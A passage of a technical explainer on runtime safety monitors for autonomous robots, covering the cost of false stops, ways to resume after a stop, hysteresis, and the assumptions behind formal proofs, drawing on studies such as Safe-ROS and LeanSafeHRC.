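All five premises are most likely to hold for slow, wheeled robots that do work that can be interrupted, in places where people can walk around them. A warehouse cart is a good example, provided it doesn't stop in front of a fire exit. A fault in a shared server might stop every cart in the building, but if each one is harmless where it stands, the main loss is working time. The premises also hold for a fixed arm behind a fence during normal production, but not while a technician is within its reach.

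Stopping the 4MOB is safe on most nights because it stops quickly, stands on four wheels and works alone on a closed runway. The exception is an emergency landing, when the operator has to fetch the stopped robot from the runway before the aircraft arrives.

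## What forced stops cost, and how robots resume

Forced stops reduce a robot's availability, the share of operating time in which it can do its task, even when the robot is harmless at a standstill. Some of this loss comes from false stops, which interrupt the robot when its invariant was not in danger. The rest comes from correct stops, which prevent harm but may also end the task. Better sensors and thresholds can reduce false stops, but the loss from a correct stop shrinks only if the robot can recover afterwards.

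### How false stops add up

A monitor makes so many checks that even a tiny error rate can cause frequent false stops. Suppose a company runs 100 robots for 10 hours a day, and each robot's monitor checks its invariant 20 times a second. Together the monitors make 72 million checks a day. If one check in a million wrongly triggers a stop, the fleet has 72 false stops a day. If each stop lasts 10 minutes, the fleet loses 12 of its 1,000 working hours, or 1.2%.

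A loss of 1.2% may be tolerable, but somebody also has to clear the stops. If an attendant spends those 10 minutes at the robot, 72 stops make 12 hours of work in a 10-hour day, too much for one person. The false stops would also make the real ones easy to miss. If a real danger arises once in 1,000 robot-hours, only one of the day's 73 stops is real. To cut false stops to one per robot every 30 working days, the company would need an error rate of about one in 22 million checks.

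If errors were independent, stopping only after two bad readings in a row would reduce the fleet's false stops to one in about 38 years. But whatever corrupts one reading, such as a stray reflection, is often still there a twentieth of a second later, so false stops would be more common than that. The 4MOB's margin would also have to grow by 7 centimetres, the distance it travels between readings at top speed.

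Error rates in research prototypes can be far higher than one in a million. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a monitor that rejects a driving command if it predicts that the car will become unsafe or unable to complete its route. In simulated runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. After a rejection the car slowed down and kept to its lane, so each error was less disruptive than a full stop. A monitor that could only stop the car would be almost useless at these error rates.

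### Stopping a faulty robot arm

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of a protective stop when the robot really is faulty. They simulated a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements). The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

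For each task, the researchers trained a barrier function *B* on 20 fault-free runs. If *B* is valid, its value should not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor tests this with a calculation that works like a series of bets on a rise. It starts with *M*₀ = 1 and updates the total at every step:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ(1 + *λ*ₜ(*B*ₜ₊₁ − *B*ₜ))

The size of the bet, *λ*ₜ, is never negative and depends only on earlier steps. If *B* is valid, the bets make no profit on average, and the probability that *M* ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. A high *M* is therefore evidence that the arm no longer moves as *B* predicts. When *M* crossed an alarm threshold, the monitor set the motion command to zero and locked the joint brakes.

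Cao and colleagues injected six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees. A fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone, in which small commands had no effect. The last two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. The researchers tested each fault from ten starting positions in each of the three tasks, for a total of 180 faulty runs, which they repeated with and without the stop. They also tried three alarm thresholds, including a patient one that requires extra evidence early in a run and an impatient one that requires less.

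| Alarm threshold | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 83 (46.11%) | 12 (6.67%) |
| Patient | 63 | 65 (36.11%) | 12 (6.67%) |
| Constant | 131 | 40 (22.22%) | 10 (5.56%) |
| Impatient | 137 | 19 (10.56%) | 10 (5.56%) |

The impatient threshold prevented most of the unsafe runs. In the runs it missed, the arm had typically left the workspace within two seconds, before the monitor could gather enough evidence.

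Without the stop, the arm completed 12 tasks, all under the 10-newton push. The stop prevented two of them. The completion rate across all six faults fell by only 1.11 percentage points because the arm never completed a task under the other five, even without the stop. In the 30 runs with the 10-newton push, the monitor raised 15 alarms, although the arm would have stayed inside the workspace every time. The alarms correctly indicated that something had changed, but the workspace rule did not require a stop.

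The low baseline therefore shows that stopping a robot has little effect on task completion when the robot could not have finished anyway. It gives almost no information about faults the robot could work around, because two lost tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

The experiment also provides little evidence about false stops. In 30 fault-free runs the monitor raised no alarms, and the arm completed 26 tasks both with and without it. However, a monitor that raised a false alarm in one run out of twenty would still have about a 21% chance of raising none in 30 runs. Each run lasted at most 15 seconds, so an arm working continuously for 10 hours a day would make at least 2,400 runs, and at that rate it would have at least 120 false stops a day. The mathematical guarantee doesn't rule this out, because with the impatient threshold it allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs.

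The faulty arm became useful again only after Cao and colleagues used a few extra runs to estimate how it responded to commands, then adjusted the commands to compensate. Completed tasks rose to 56.11% and unsafe runs fell to 0.56%. Recovery was also the weak point in Tsai and Hariri's driving tests. Their monitor raised the share of missions completed under faulty commands from about 44% to 73%, but in all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback had taken over and could not complete the mission.

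### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive monitors

Engineers want a monitor that misses no real danger, rarely stops the robot without need, and is small enough to verify. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot do all of this. They define the properties as follows:

- A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
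- A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the controller's proposed action would be a safety risk.
- A sensitive monitor keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

A monitor that never lets the car move is sensitive and easy to verify, but not tolerant. Automatic emergency braking is usually not sensitive, because it may brake too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can be both tolerant and sensitive, but that system normally includes large neural networks that nobody can verify.

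The properties conflict in snow, where a laser scanner picks up reflections from snowflakes as well as from obstacles. If the monitor treats every nearby reflection as an obstacle, it will brake on an empty road. A crude filter that discards scattered reflections may also discard those from a real obstacle. A better filter could distinguish snowflakes from obstacles but would make the monitor harder to verify.

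This argument is about perception and is not a mathematical proof, so it is stronger when the danger is harder to recognize. It is convincing for a car on a snowy road. It matters less for the 4MOB at a prohibited zone, where the monitor only has to measure a distance, although position errors there also mean accepting either more false stops or a weaker guarantee.

Jackson and colleagues propose that the untrusted controller should find the evidence and the monitor should only check it. The controller filters out the snow and selects laser readings that show the road is clear. It sends these to the monitor as a certificate, together with the action it wants to take. In the full design, the scanner signs its readings so that the controller can't invent any. The monitor then checks that:

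1. no reading is closer than the car's stopping distance;
2. the readings extend across the whole lane, from side to side and top to bottom;
3. no gap between neighbouring readings exceeds a set limit.

Each reading is evidence that nothing blocks the line between the scanner and the point that reflected the light. An obstacle both taller and wider than the permitted gaps therefore can't be within the stopping distance. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow and removes its readings, the remaining readings have a hole, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

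The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear and rejected them when the researchers made the controller filter out the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller software that produced the certificates, and the team proved the monitor's code correct by hand.

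Certified control can still cause false stops. A paper bag leaves the same hole in the readings as a rock of the same size, so the car would stop for both. The design also adds a new cause, because a controller bug that produces a bad certificate will stop the car on a clear road. Safety no longer depends on the controller's perception, but the car still relies on it to keep driving. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they concede that this is more problematic when the intervention is itself risky.

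### A bound on needless interventions

Ideally, a safety filter would override a command only if the robot had no safe way to continue after it. A filter can't test every possible continuation, so Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, test a random sample. In every control cycle, their filter does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the nominal command would lead to.
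2. It draws *N* random sequences of later commands and simulates each one from that state.
3. If at least one sequence is safe throughout, it allows the nominal command and stores the safest sequence as a backup.
4. If every sequence is unsafe, it overrides the nominal command with the next command from the stored backup.

In their single-robot test, every candidate backup ended with the robot at rest, so the robot could remain in its final state indefinitely.

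The filter might intervene needlessly if its sample happened to miss a safe sequence. Park and colleagues limit this risk by choosing a sample size that satisfies

*N* ≥ (2/*ε*)(ln(1/*β*) + 1)

When the filter intervenes, the probability that one more draw would produce a safe sequence is at most *ε*, with confidence of at least 1 − *β*. For *ε* = 0.1 and *β* = 10⁻¹⁶, this bound requires 757 samples, because if even one draw in ten were safe, 757 draws would almost certainly include a safe one.

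The bound depends on how the filter draws its samples. Park and colleagues compared two methods, each with 757 samples and therefore the same guarantee. The first spread its samples over several routes around the obstacles, and the second concentrated them around a single route. Across a grid of starting positions, the first method intervened at 4,672 and the second at 5,730. In one run, the second left the robot stuck while the first got it to its goal. Increasing the first method's samples from 379 to 7,569 reduced its interventions by less than 4%.

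A filter that searches in the wrong place can therefore satisfy the bound and still override commands when a safe route exists. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not measure how restrictive a filter is in absolute terms.

They also tested the filter on simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights, with 100 cases for each number of cars:

| Cars | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter | Cases with an intervention |
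|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

With five cars, the filter intervened in 23 cases that would have ended without a collision. These interventions may be acceptable given that the filter prevented 15 collisions, especially if a car only has to slow down briefly. They would be much more disruptive if every intervention were a forced stop that somebody had to clear.

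### When people bypass a safeguard

Interruptions can also make people less safe, because they give workers a reason to disable the protection. According to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of German accident insurers, about 1,000 experts consulted for a 2006 report estimated that people had permanently or temporarily tampered with protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. People often did this to simplify or speed up their work.

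A later survey of 840 workplace safety specialists ended in 2022. They estimated that tampering affected more than a quarter of machines and caused about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal, according to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022). DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* adds that tampering and the resulting accidents were more common where managers tolerated tampering. Because these figures are specialists' estimates rather than inspection counts, the fall from 37% to about a quarter may not be a real improvement.

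The surveys cover guards and similar devices on machines, not monitors on autonomous robots, and false stops are only one possible motive for tampering. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes much of the tampering to machines that offer no safe way to set them up, adjust them or find faults. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* reports that researchers at Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory identified poor machine design as a major influence. Workers often found the guards impractical and felt they got in the way of the job. A robot monitor that blocks a necessary task, such as measuring a lamp near a prohibited zone, would create the same incentive to tamper even if it never gave a false alarm.

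A less sensitive monitor can therefore protect more people. Suppose a strict monitor prevents 95% of accidents on robots where it is active, but workers bypass it on a quarter of the fleet. It then prevents about 71% of accidents overall. A more tolerant monitor that prevents 80% of accidents would be safer if nobody bypassed it.

Manufacturers can also remove a safeguard. The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep its drones out of restricted airspace. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its US apps would replace the no-fly zones with "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots still need the FAA's permission to fly there, but the app only warns them. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* confirms that the system no longer blocks drones from entering.

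DJI gave several reasons for the decision. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had never made geofencing mandatory. DJI's airport zones did not always match the FAA's, which confused pilots. Pilots who got instant approval through the FAA's automated system could still have to wait for DJI to review an application and unlock the drone manually. DJI said these delays particularly harmed public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. It denied that politics had influenced the decision.

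DJI's geofence had produced false stops and was slow to reset. The company could have addressed both problems by using the FAA's map and unlocking a zone automatically once the FAA approved a flight. Instead, it adopted the map and stopped enforcing the zones. The old geofence could keep an authorized pilot on the ground, which is hard to reconcile with DJI's description of it as educational rather than a means of enforcement.

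DJI had begun making the same change in Europe in January 2024 and said, without giving figures, that there was no evidence of increased risk there. The American announcement came shortly after a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft in Los Angeles, so the change can't have caused that collision. Investigators were still looking for the drone's operator at the time, according to EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S*.

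### Restarting after a stop

The time lost to a stop depends largely on how the robot is restarted. In the fleet of 100 robots, suppose 60 of the 72 daily false stops could clear themselves within 20 seconds and the other 12 each needed an attendant for 10 minutes. The daily lost time would fall from 12 hours to 2 hours and 20 minutes, with no change in the number of stops.

The cautious alternative is to latch every stop until a person resets it, which gives someone a chance to find the cause. But a reset adds little safety if the person presses the button without looking for the cause, as an attendant with 72 false stops to clear might do.

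In SafeGate, Obi and colleagues use the strictest form of latching. The halt state is absorbing, so nothing the robot's planner does can end it, and they describe no procedure for a reset. But the monitor records the time, the action and the condition that failed, which would help a person decide whether to restart the robot. If each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false violation and a task involved 50 checks, about 5% of healthy tasks would end in a permanent halt.

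The conditions for restarting can instead depend on the danger. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, studied a manufacturing cell in which a person works with a robot arm and a spot welder. Their safety analysis includes these rules:

| Situation | Response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | Robot stops | Operator has left the workbench |
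| Operator enters the guarded area while the robot is moving or the welder is active | Welder switches off; robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance | Operator has left and acknowledged a notification |
| Operator is close to the active welder while the robot is working | Welder switches off; robot stops | Operator has left, followed by a reset procedure |

Gleirscher and Calinescu generate the safety controller automatically from a model of the cell. Engineers list the possible responses and ways of resuming, and can score each one for disruption to production, nuisance to the operator and effort for the machines. Stopping the robot near the welder, for example, scores 10 for disruption, 2 for nuisance and 1 for effort. The model also contains assumed probabilities, such as a 5% chance that the sensor fails to detect the operator. A program called PRISM then searches for the combination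 of responses that best meets the engineers' goals. It can also check that the cell can still finish its production cycle after a hazard.

Controllers that PRISM optimized for productivity generally avoided accidents less reliably than those it optimized for their safety responses. Productivity should therefore not be the only goal, and Gleirscher and Calinescu's method can maximize it within fixed limits on risk and injury severity. The scores are the engineers' judgements, so a different view of how much a stop annoys the operator could produce a different controller.

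Automatic resumption also gives the monitor more ways to fail. A bug could restart the arm while the operator is still beside it. To catch such bugs, *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) generates tests that compare the final code with a simpler model of the intended behavior, including the steps for resuming.

### Switching back from a backup controller

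A monitor that switches a robot to a backup controller also needs a rule for switching back. If the same boundary triggers both switches, control may alternate rapidly between the main and backup controllers.

This would happen on the 4MOB with the brakes as its backup and the values assumed earlier. At top speed, the monitor brakes 1.64 metres from a prohibited zone. One 0.3-second cycle later, the robot is 1.27 metres away and has slowed to 1.1 metres per second. At that speed it doesn't need to brake until it is 1.13 metres away, so the monitor releases the brakes. If the planner accelerates towards the zone again, the monitor must brake again one cycle later. By the time the robot stops for good, about 1 centimetre from the zone, the monitor has released the brakes four times. The robot never enters the zone, but the repeated jolts could damage the machine or its load.

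The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Suppose the monitor releases the brakes only when the robot is at least 50 centimetres farther from the zone than its current speed requires. The brakes now stay on for four cycles, until the robot has slowed to 0.2 metres per second, 68 centimetres from the zone. If the planner has found a better route, the robot can continue from there. If the robot still heads for the zone, the monitor brakes again after 0.9 seconds. The robot then stops 9 centimetres from the zone and stays there, because it no longer has the extra 50 centimetres needed to release the brakes.

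Hysteresis adds some delay when the nominal controller recovers quickly, because the robot has to slow down much further before it can continue. When the controller does not recover, the robot gets one more attempt instead of four, and then needs a person to move it or a backup controller that can drive it away from the zone.

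## What a proof about a monitor guarantees

Every proof about a safety monitor is conditional. At best, it shows that the robot can never reach a catastrophic state as long as a list of assumptions holds:

(motion ∧ sensing ∧ timing ∧ actuators) → AG(¬catastrophic)

A proof about a monitor assumes that the robot and everything near it move as the model allows, the measurements are accurate enough, the monitor reacts quickly enough, and each intervention has its intended effect. Most proofs also assume that the robot starts in a safe state and that the nominal controller can't bypass the monitor. If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the robot.

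The values assumed for the 4MOB show how little it takes. In each row below, one assumption fails and the others hold:

| Assumption | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians move at up to 5 km/h | A person runs at 10 km/h | The runner can reach the robot before it has stopped |
| Position is accurate to 0.5 m | Position is wrong by 2.5 m | The robot enters the prohibited zone before the monitor brakes |
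| The monitor reacts within 0.3 s | One reaction takes 0.6 s | The robot enters the zone at 0.6 m/s |
| The brakes slow the robot at 1 m/s² | They work at half strength | The robot enters the zone at 0.86 m/s |

Some newer proofs cover only the monitor's decisions, whereas the theorems of Mitsch and colleagues also cover the robot's motion.

### LeanSafeHRC and its table of responses

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor, written in Lean 4, for robots that share a workspace with people. Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof checker. The proofs apply to the same definitions that run as the monitor, so engineers don't have to show that a separate program matches the proven one.

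An engineer sets four thresholds: a warning distance, a stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum contact force. The monitor first rates the situation as safe, warning or danger from the distance between person and robot. Other readings can raise this rating but never lower it. Excessive speed raises it to at least warning, excessive force to at least danger, and an emergency signal to emergency. The monitor then looks up its response:

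| Rating | Permitted responses | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that the monitor always chooses a permitted response, that no other permitted response is less restrictive, and that the robot continues unrestricted only when the rating is safe. An emergency rating therefore always produces an emergency stop. The monitor gave the expected responses in seven test scenarios, which together covered all four ratings.

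A person could check a table this small by hand. The advantage of the proof is that Lean can recheck it whenever the code changes. If a programmer later made the monitor continue during a warning, Lean would reject the proof.

The theorems link ratings to responses, but they don't model how the robot moves or show that a rating is correct. Suppose an engineer enters a stop distance of 0.5, meaning metres, but the sensor reports centimetres. The monitor would not order a protective stop for closeness until the person was half a centimetre away, and every theorem would still hold. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to each system's engineers and excludes sensor data collection from the proof. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot or with live sensors.

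The table can also contain the wrong response. Excessive force leads to a protective stop, which could leave a person trapped if the robot is crushing them against an object. Masson cites a 2010 study by Malm and colleagues in which most accidents between people and robots involved this kind of crushing. The proof guarantees that the robot stops, but engineers have to decide whether it should back away instead.

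### Safe-ROS and the missing deadline

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety system for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. They formulated one requirement from an earlier hazard analysis precisely: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately.

The safety program has a single rule. When the fact "too close" appears in its memory, it sends a stop command and then records the fact "stopped". The researchers used a model checker to explore every possible execution of this program and confirm that:

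□(too close → ♢ stopped)

The proof shows that whenever the program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. The model checker can't express time limits, so "immediately" in the requirement became "eventually" in the proof. A program that waited an hour before sending the stop command would also pass. The researchers wanted a safety property with a deadline but proved a liveness property. They acknowledge this limit and leave the timing to future work.

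The program records that the robot has "stopped" after sending the stop command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped turning, so the proof would hold even for a robot with no working brakes.

A second proof covers the software that passes driving commands to the motors. This software must replace each command with zero speed when the safety program requests a stop, and forward commands unchanged at all other times. The software is written in Python, but the researchers proved these properties for a simplified model in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Someone still has to check that the Python program matches the model. In the model, the software sends a zero-speed command only when a new driving command arrives, so the proof does not cover a planner that hangs while the robot is still following its last command.

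The 5-centimetre threshold needs its own justification. With the reaction time and braking rate assumed for the 4MOB, a robot could stop within 5 centimetres only from a speed below about 0.14 metres per second. The threshold also applies to the shortest laser reading, which is measured from the scanner. A reading of 5 centimetres therefore means 5 centimetres of clearance only if the scanner is at the robot's edge or the software corrects for its position.

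Benjumea and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory. In the simulation, it had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety system stopped it so often that the researchers changed the navigation settings to keep its planned routes out of unsafe areas, but the robot was still stopped several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. These tests suggest that the stop works after a detection, but they do not show how often the robot misses obstacles.

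The researchers place further limits on their claim. Their safety system is meant to be independent, but the prototype shares its laser scanner and computer with the navigation software. They did not verify the operating system or the software that carries messages between programs. They also point out that stopping near a hazard may not be safe, and that a complete safety argument would have to cover recovery and fault tolerance.

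Elsewhere, however, they write that with a verified, independent safety system in charge, "critical safety properties are always preserved" even if other components are unreliable. This claim is too strong for the prototype, because a fault in the shared scanner could give both the planner and the safety system wrong data.

### A humanoid beside the wrong switch

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* reports tests on a real robot in which several of these assumptions could be measured. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the arms of a Unitree G1, which had to operate one of two switches on a wall. A safety filter kept the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from the other switch.

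The operator made 12 attempts, six from each of two standing positions. Each time, the operator first tried to use the correct switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong one. The robot completed ten of the 12 operations and never touched the wrong switch. This is a small sample. If the robot had a 22% chance of touching the wrong switch on each attempt, there would still be a 5% chance of it never doing so in 12 attempts. The switches were not connected to a power supply, so the tests provide no evidence about work on live equipment.

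The filter changed the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles at the first position and 26.78% at the second. One likely reason for the difference is that the tool started about 12 centimetres from the protected area at the second position, compared with 28 at the first. The operator approached the wrong switch on purpose in every attempt, so normal work might need fewer corrections.

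The control loop was meant to run 50 times a second, which allows 20 milliseconds per cycle. It exceeded this limit 417 times at the first position and 44 times at the second, and the slowest cycle took 36.8 milliseconds. A tool moving at half a metre per second would travel another 8 millimetres in the extra 16.8 milliseconds. A 5-centimetre margin is large enough to cover that, but a proof that assumed 20-millisecond cycles would not apply to the longer ones.

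The arm also lagged slightly behind its commands. The filter kept the commanded position from coming closer to the protected area than its limit of 50.00 millimetres, but the measured position came within 49.04 millimetres. The researchers had allowed for this by checking both positions, and the arm withdrew automatically when either reached the limit while the command was still moving it closer.

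When the filter can't find an acceptable command, it holds the arm still. One hold lasted 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the wrong switch, where the filter's geometry calculation no longer worked. Because the arm wasn't moving, the calculation kept failing, and the robot couldn't recover until the operator ordered the arm to return. No collision occurred.

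The filter also depends on a map of the switches, which it builds once, from the robot's head camera, before the arm starts moving. The researchers tested an outdated map only in simulation, with a robot that pressed a button with its finger:

| Change to the panel | Result with the old map | Forbidden contact |
|---|---|---|
| Moved 30 mm sideways | Correct button pressed | None |
| Rotated by 5 degrees | Button not pressed | None |

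The old map therefore caused a missed operation but no unsafe contact. This is encouraging, but there was only one run for each change. The filter kept the finger 60 millimetres from the neighbouring buttons, so an error of 30 millimetres used only half the margin. If the error exceeded 60 millimetres, the filter could allow contact with the wrong button while satisfying every constraint on its map.

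An operator can also defeat the protection by selecting the wrong switch. Before each attempt, the operator selects which switch to use, and the filter stops guarding it. If the selection is wrong, the filter guards the correct switch and leaves the wrong one exposed.

### Situations the sensors cannot distinguish

Wan and colleagues proved a limit on how well software can handle situations that produce similar sensor readings but require different actions.

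In the 4MOB's original design, for example, the monitor could not tell a lamp, which the robot has to approach, from a pedestrian. Let *α* be the probability that the monitor wrongly lets the robot approach a pedestrian, and *β* the probability that it wrongly keeps the robot away from a lamp. Let *δ* measure how different the readings are, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. Then:

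*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

This is because the monitor can base its decision only on the readings. If lamps and pedestrians look identical in the readings, a monitor that lets the robot approach 95% of lamps will also let it approach 95% of pedestrians. If *δ* is 0.2 and the monitor may let the robot approach at most 1% of pedestrians, it must keep the robot away from at least 79% of lamps. Collecting more readings doesn't help if the two always look the same.

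The 4MOB's third laser scanner removed this ambiguity. Without a new sensor, engineers have three options:

- They can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by keeping all pedestrians off the runway.
- They can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, such as keeping the robot at a distance.
- They can switch to a backup, such as a forced stop.

The last two options would prevent the 4MOB from measuring lamps, and the first relies on people following an operating rule.

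If the readings are imperfect but still informative, Wan and colleagues can give a guarantee in the form of a probability. Their monitor estimates a range of states that the robot might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If it does this with a fixed calculation, then:

Pr(violation) ≤ Γ + *η*

Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the estimated range at any time during the mission. *η* is the probability that the rest of the safety argument fails, for instance because the backup controller doesn't work as expected. If Γ is one in 1,000 and *η* is one in 10,000, the risk is at most 11 in 10,000 missions. This bound holds whatever the nominal controller proposes.

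Engineers can easily underestimate Γ. Suppose a monitor tracks 13 quantities and has a 95% confidence interval for each. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct at once only about 51% of the time. The monitor needs a range that is reliable for all the quantities together and throughout the mission.

### Conflicts between safety rules

Even when the strategy for each invariant is proved correct, the strategies may conflict with each other. Masson describes an autonomous car that must brake when it is too close to the car in front and accelerate when the car behind is too close. If both cars are too close, the rules require opposite actions. Such a conflict could create a new hazard or reopen a path to a catastrophic state that one of the strategies was supposed to block.

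SMOF finds a strategy for each invariant separately and then checks the strategies together:

1. The engineer merges the models and links the quantities that they share. On the 4MOB, for example, the speed rule and the collision rule must refer to the same speed.
2. If any strategy activates an intervention, the merged model applies its effects wherever that intervention appears, subject to its preconditions.
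3. The engineer lists pairs of interventions that must never be active together. For each pair *i* and *j*, the model checker NuSMV tests AG(¬(*i* ∧ *j*)), which means that no reachable state activates both.
4. NuSMV checks permissiveness again.

NuSMV easily detects direct contradictions, such as one intervention that raises a speed and another that lowers it. The list is for conflicts that the simplified models don't show. For example, braking hard while turning sharply might tip a robot over, but a model with only speed and distance can't represent this.

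Permissiveness has to be checked again when strategies are combined, because an intervention for one rule can make states unreachable that another strategy kept reachable. The 4MOB's speed strategy lets the robot change freely between all permitted speeds. But if the only protection at a prohibited zone is the permanent forced stop, a robot that stops there can never move again. The combination is therefore less permissive than the speed strategy alone, even though the two strategies don't conflict.

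The permissiveness check can also expose mistakes in the merged model. In the thesis, the printed lines that link the two speeds use the speed rule's variable twice and omit the collision rule's. This is probably just a misprint, but taken literally, the lines prevent the robot from moving below the speed margin, so a robot that starts at rest can never start moving. Such a model would pass the safety check only because a robot that never moves can't break any of the four rules, and it would fail the permissiveness check because no moving state would be reachable.

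Masson found no conflicts among the 4MOB's four strategies. This was an easy test, because all the interventions slow the robot, stop it or limit its turns. None makes it speed up, partly because Masson assumes that the robot isn't responsible for being hit from behind. Engineers can't always make that assumption for a car. They may have to give one rule priority over another, or make the car act early enough that it never needs to brake and accelerate at once.

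The probability bound from Wan and colleagues similarly covers only a single monitor through which every command passes. If separate monitors controlled the wheels and the arm, for example, engineers would have to work out the risk again.

### Testing the assumptions

These proofs arguably cover the easy part of the problem. Comparing a distance with a threshold takes one line of code, but measuring the distance to a person can require a complicated perception system. LeanSafeHRC needs the distance supplied as a number. For the model check of Safe-ROS, the researchers replaced the laser data with simple facts such as "too close". In the switching study, somebody had to select the cabinets and handles in the camera image before the filter could build its map. The difficulty of perception is also why Jackson and colleagues doubt that a conventional monitor can be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive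 all at once.

Defenders of the proofs can reply that a proof reduces a large problem to a short list of assumptions, and that engineers have no comparable list for a learned planner. Engineers can test each assumption, for example by measuring the braking distance on wet concrete, and the robot can check some of them while it works. A simple timer can stop the robot if the monitor misses a cycle. The robot can also compare its commanded and measured positions, as the humanoid's filter does. On the 4MOB's airfield, a monitor that could detect the markings of the prohibited zones could stop the robot if the markings didn't match the stored map.

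This reply is convincing for brakes, timing and simple position measurements, because the robot can often detect when one of them fails. It is weaker for a perception system that recognises people. If the system misses a pedestrian, the remaining data may look exactly like data from an empty runway, and Wan and colleagues' result means that no monitor can reliably tell the two situations apart when the readings are the same.

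Testing can show that such errors are rare, but it takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, under the conditions the robot will meet in use.

The objection is therefore strong for a robot in a crowd but much weaker for one that only has to stay out of a fixed zone and can check its position with a second system. In both cases, engineers can use the list of assumptions to decide what to retest after a change. New tyres, a different scanner or a relocated boundary can each invalidate an old test result.
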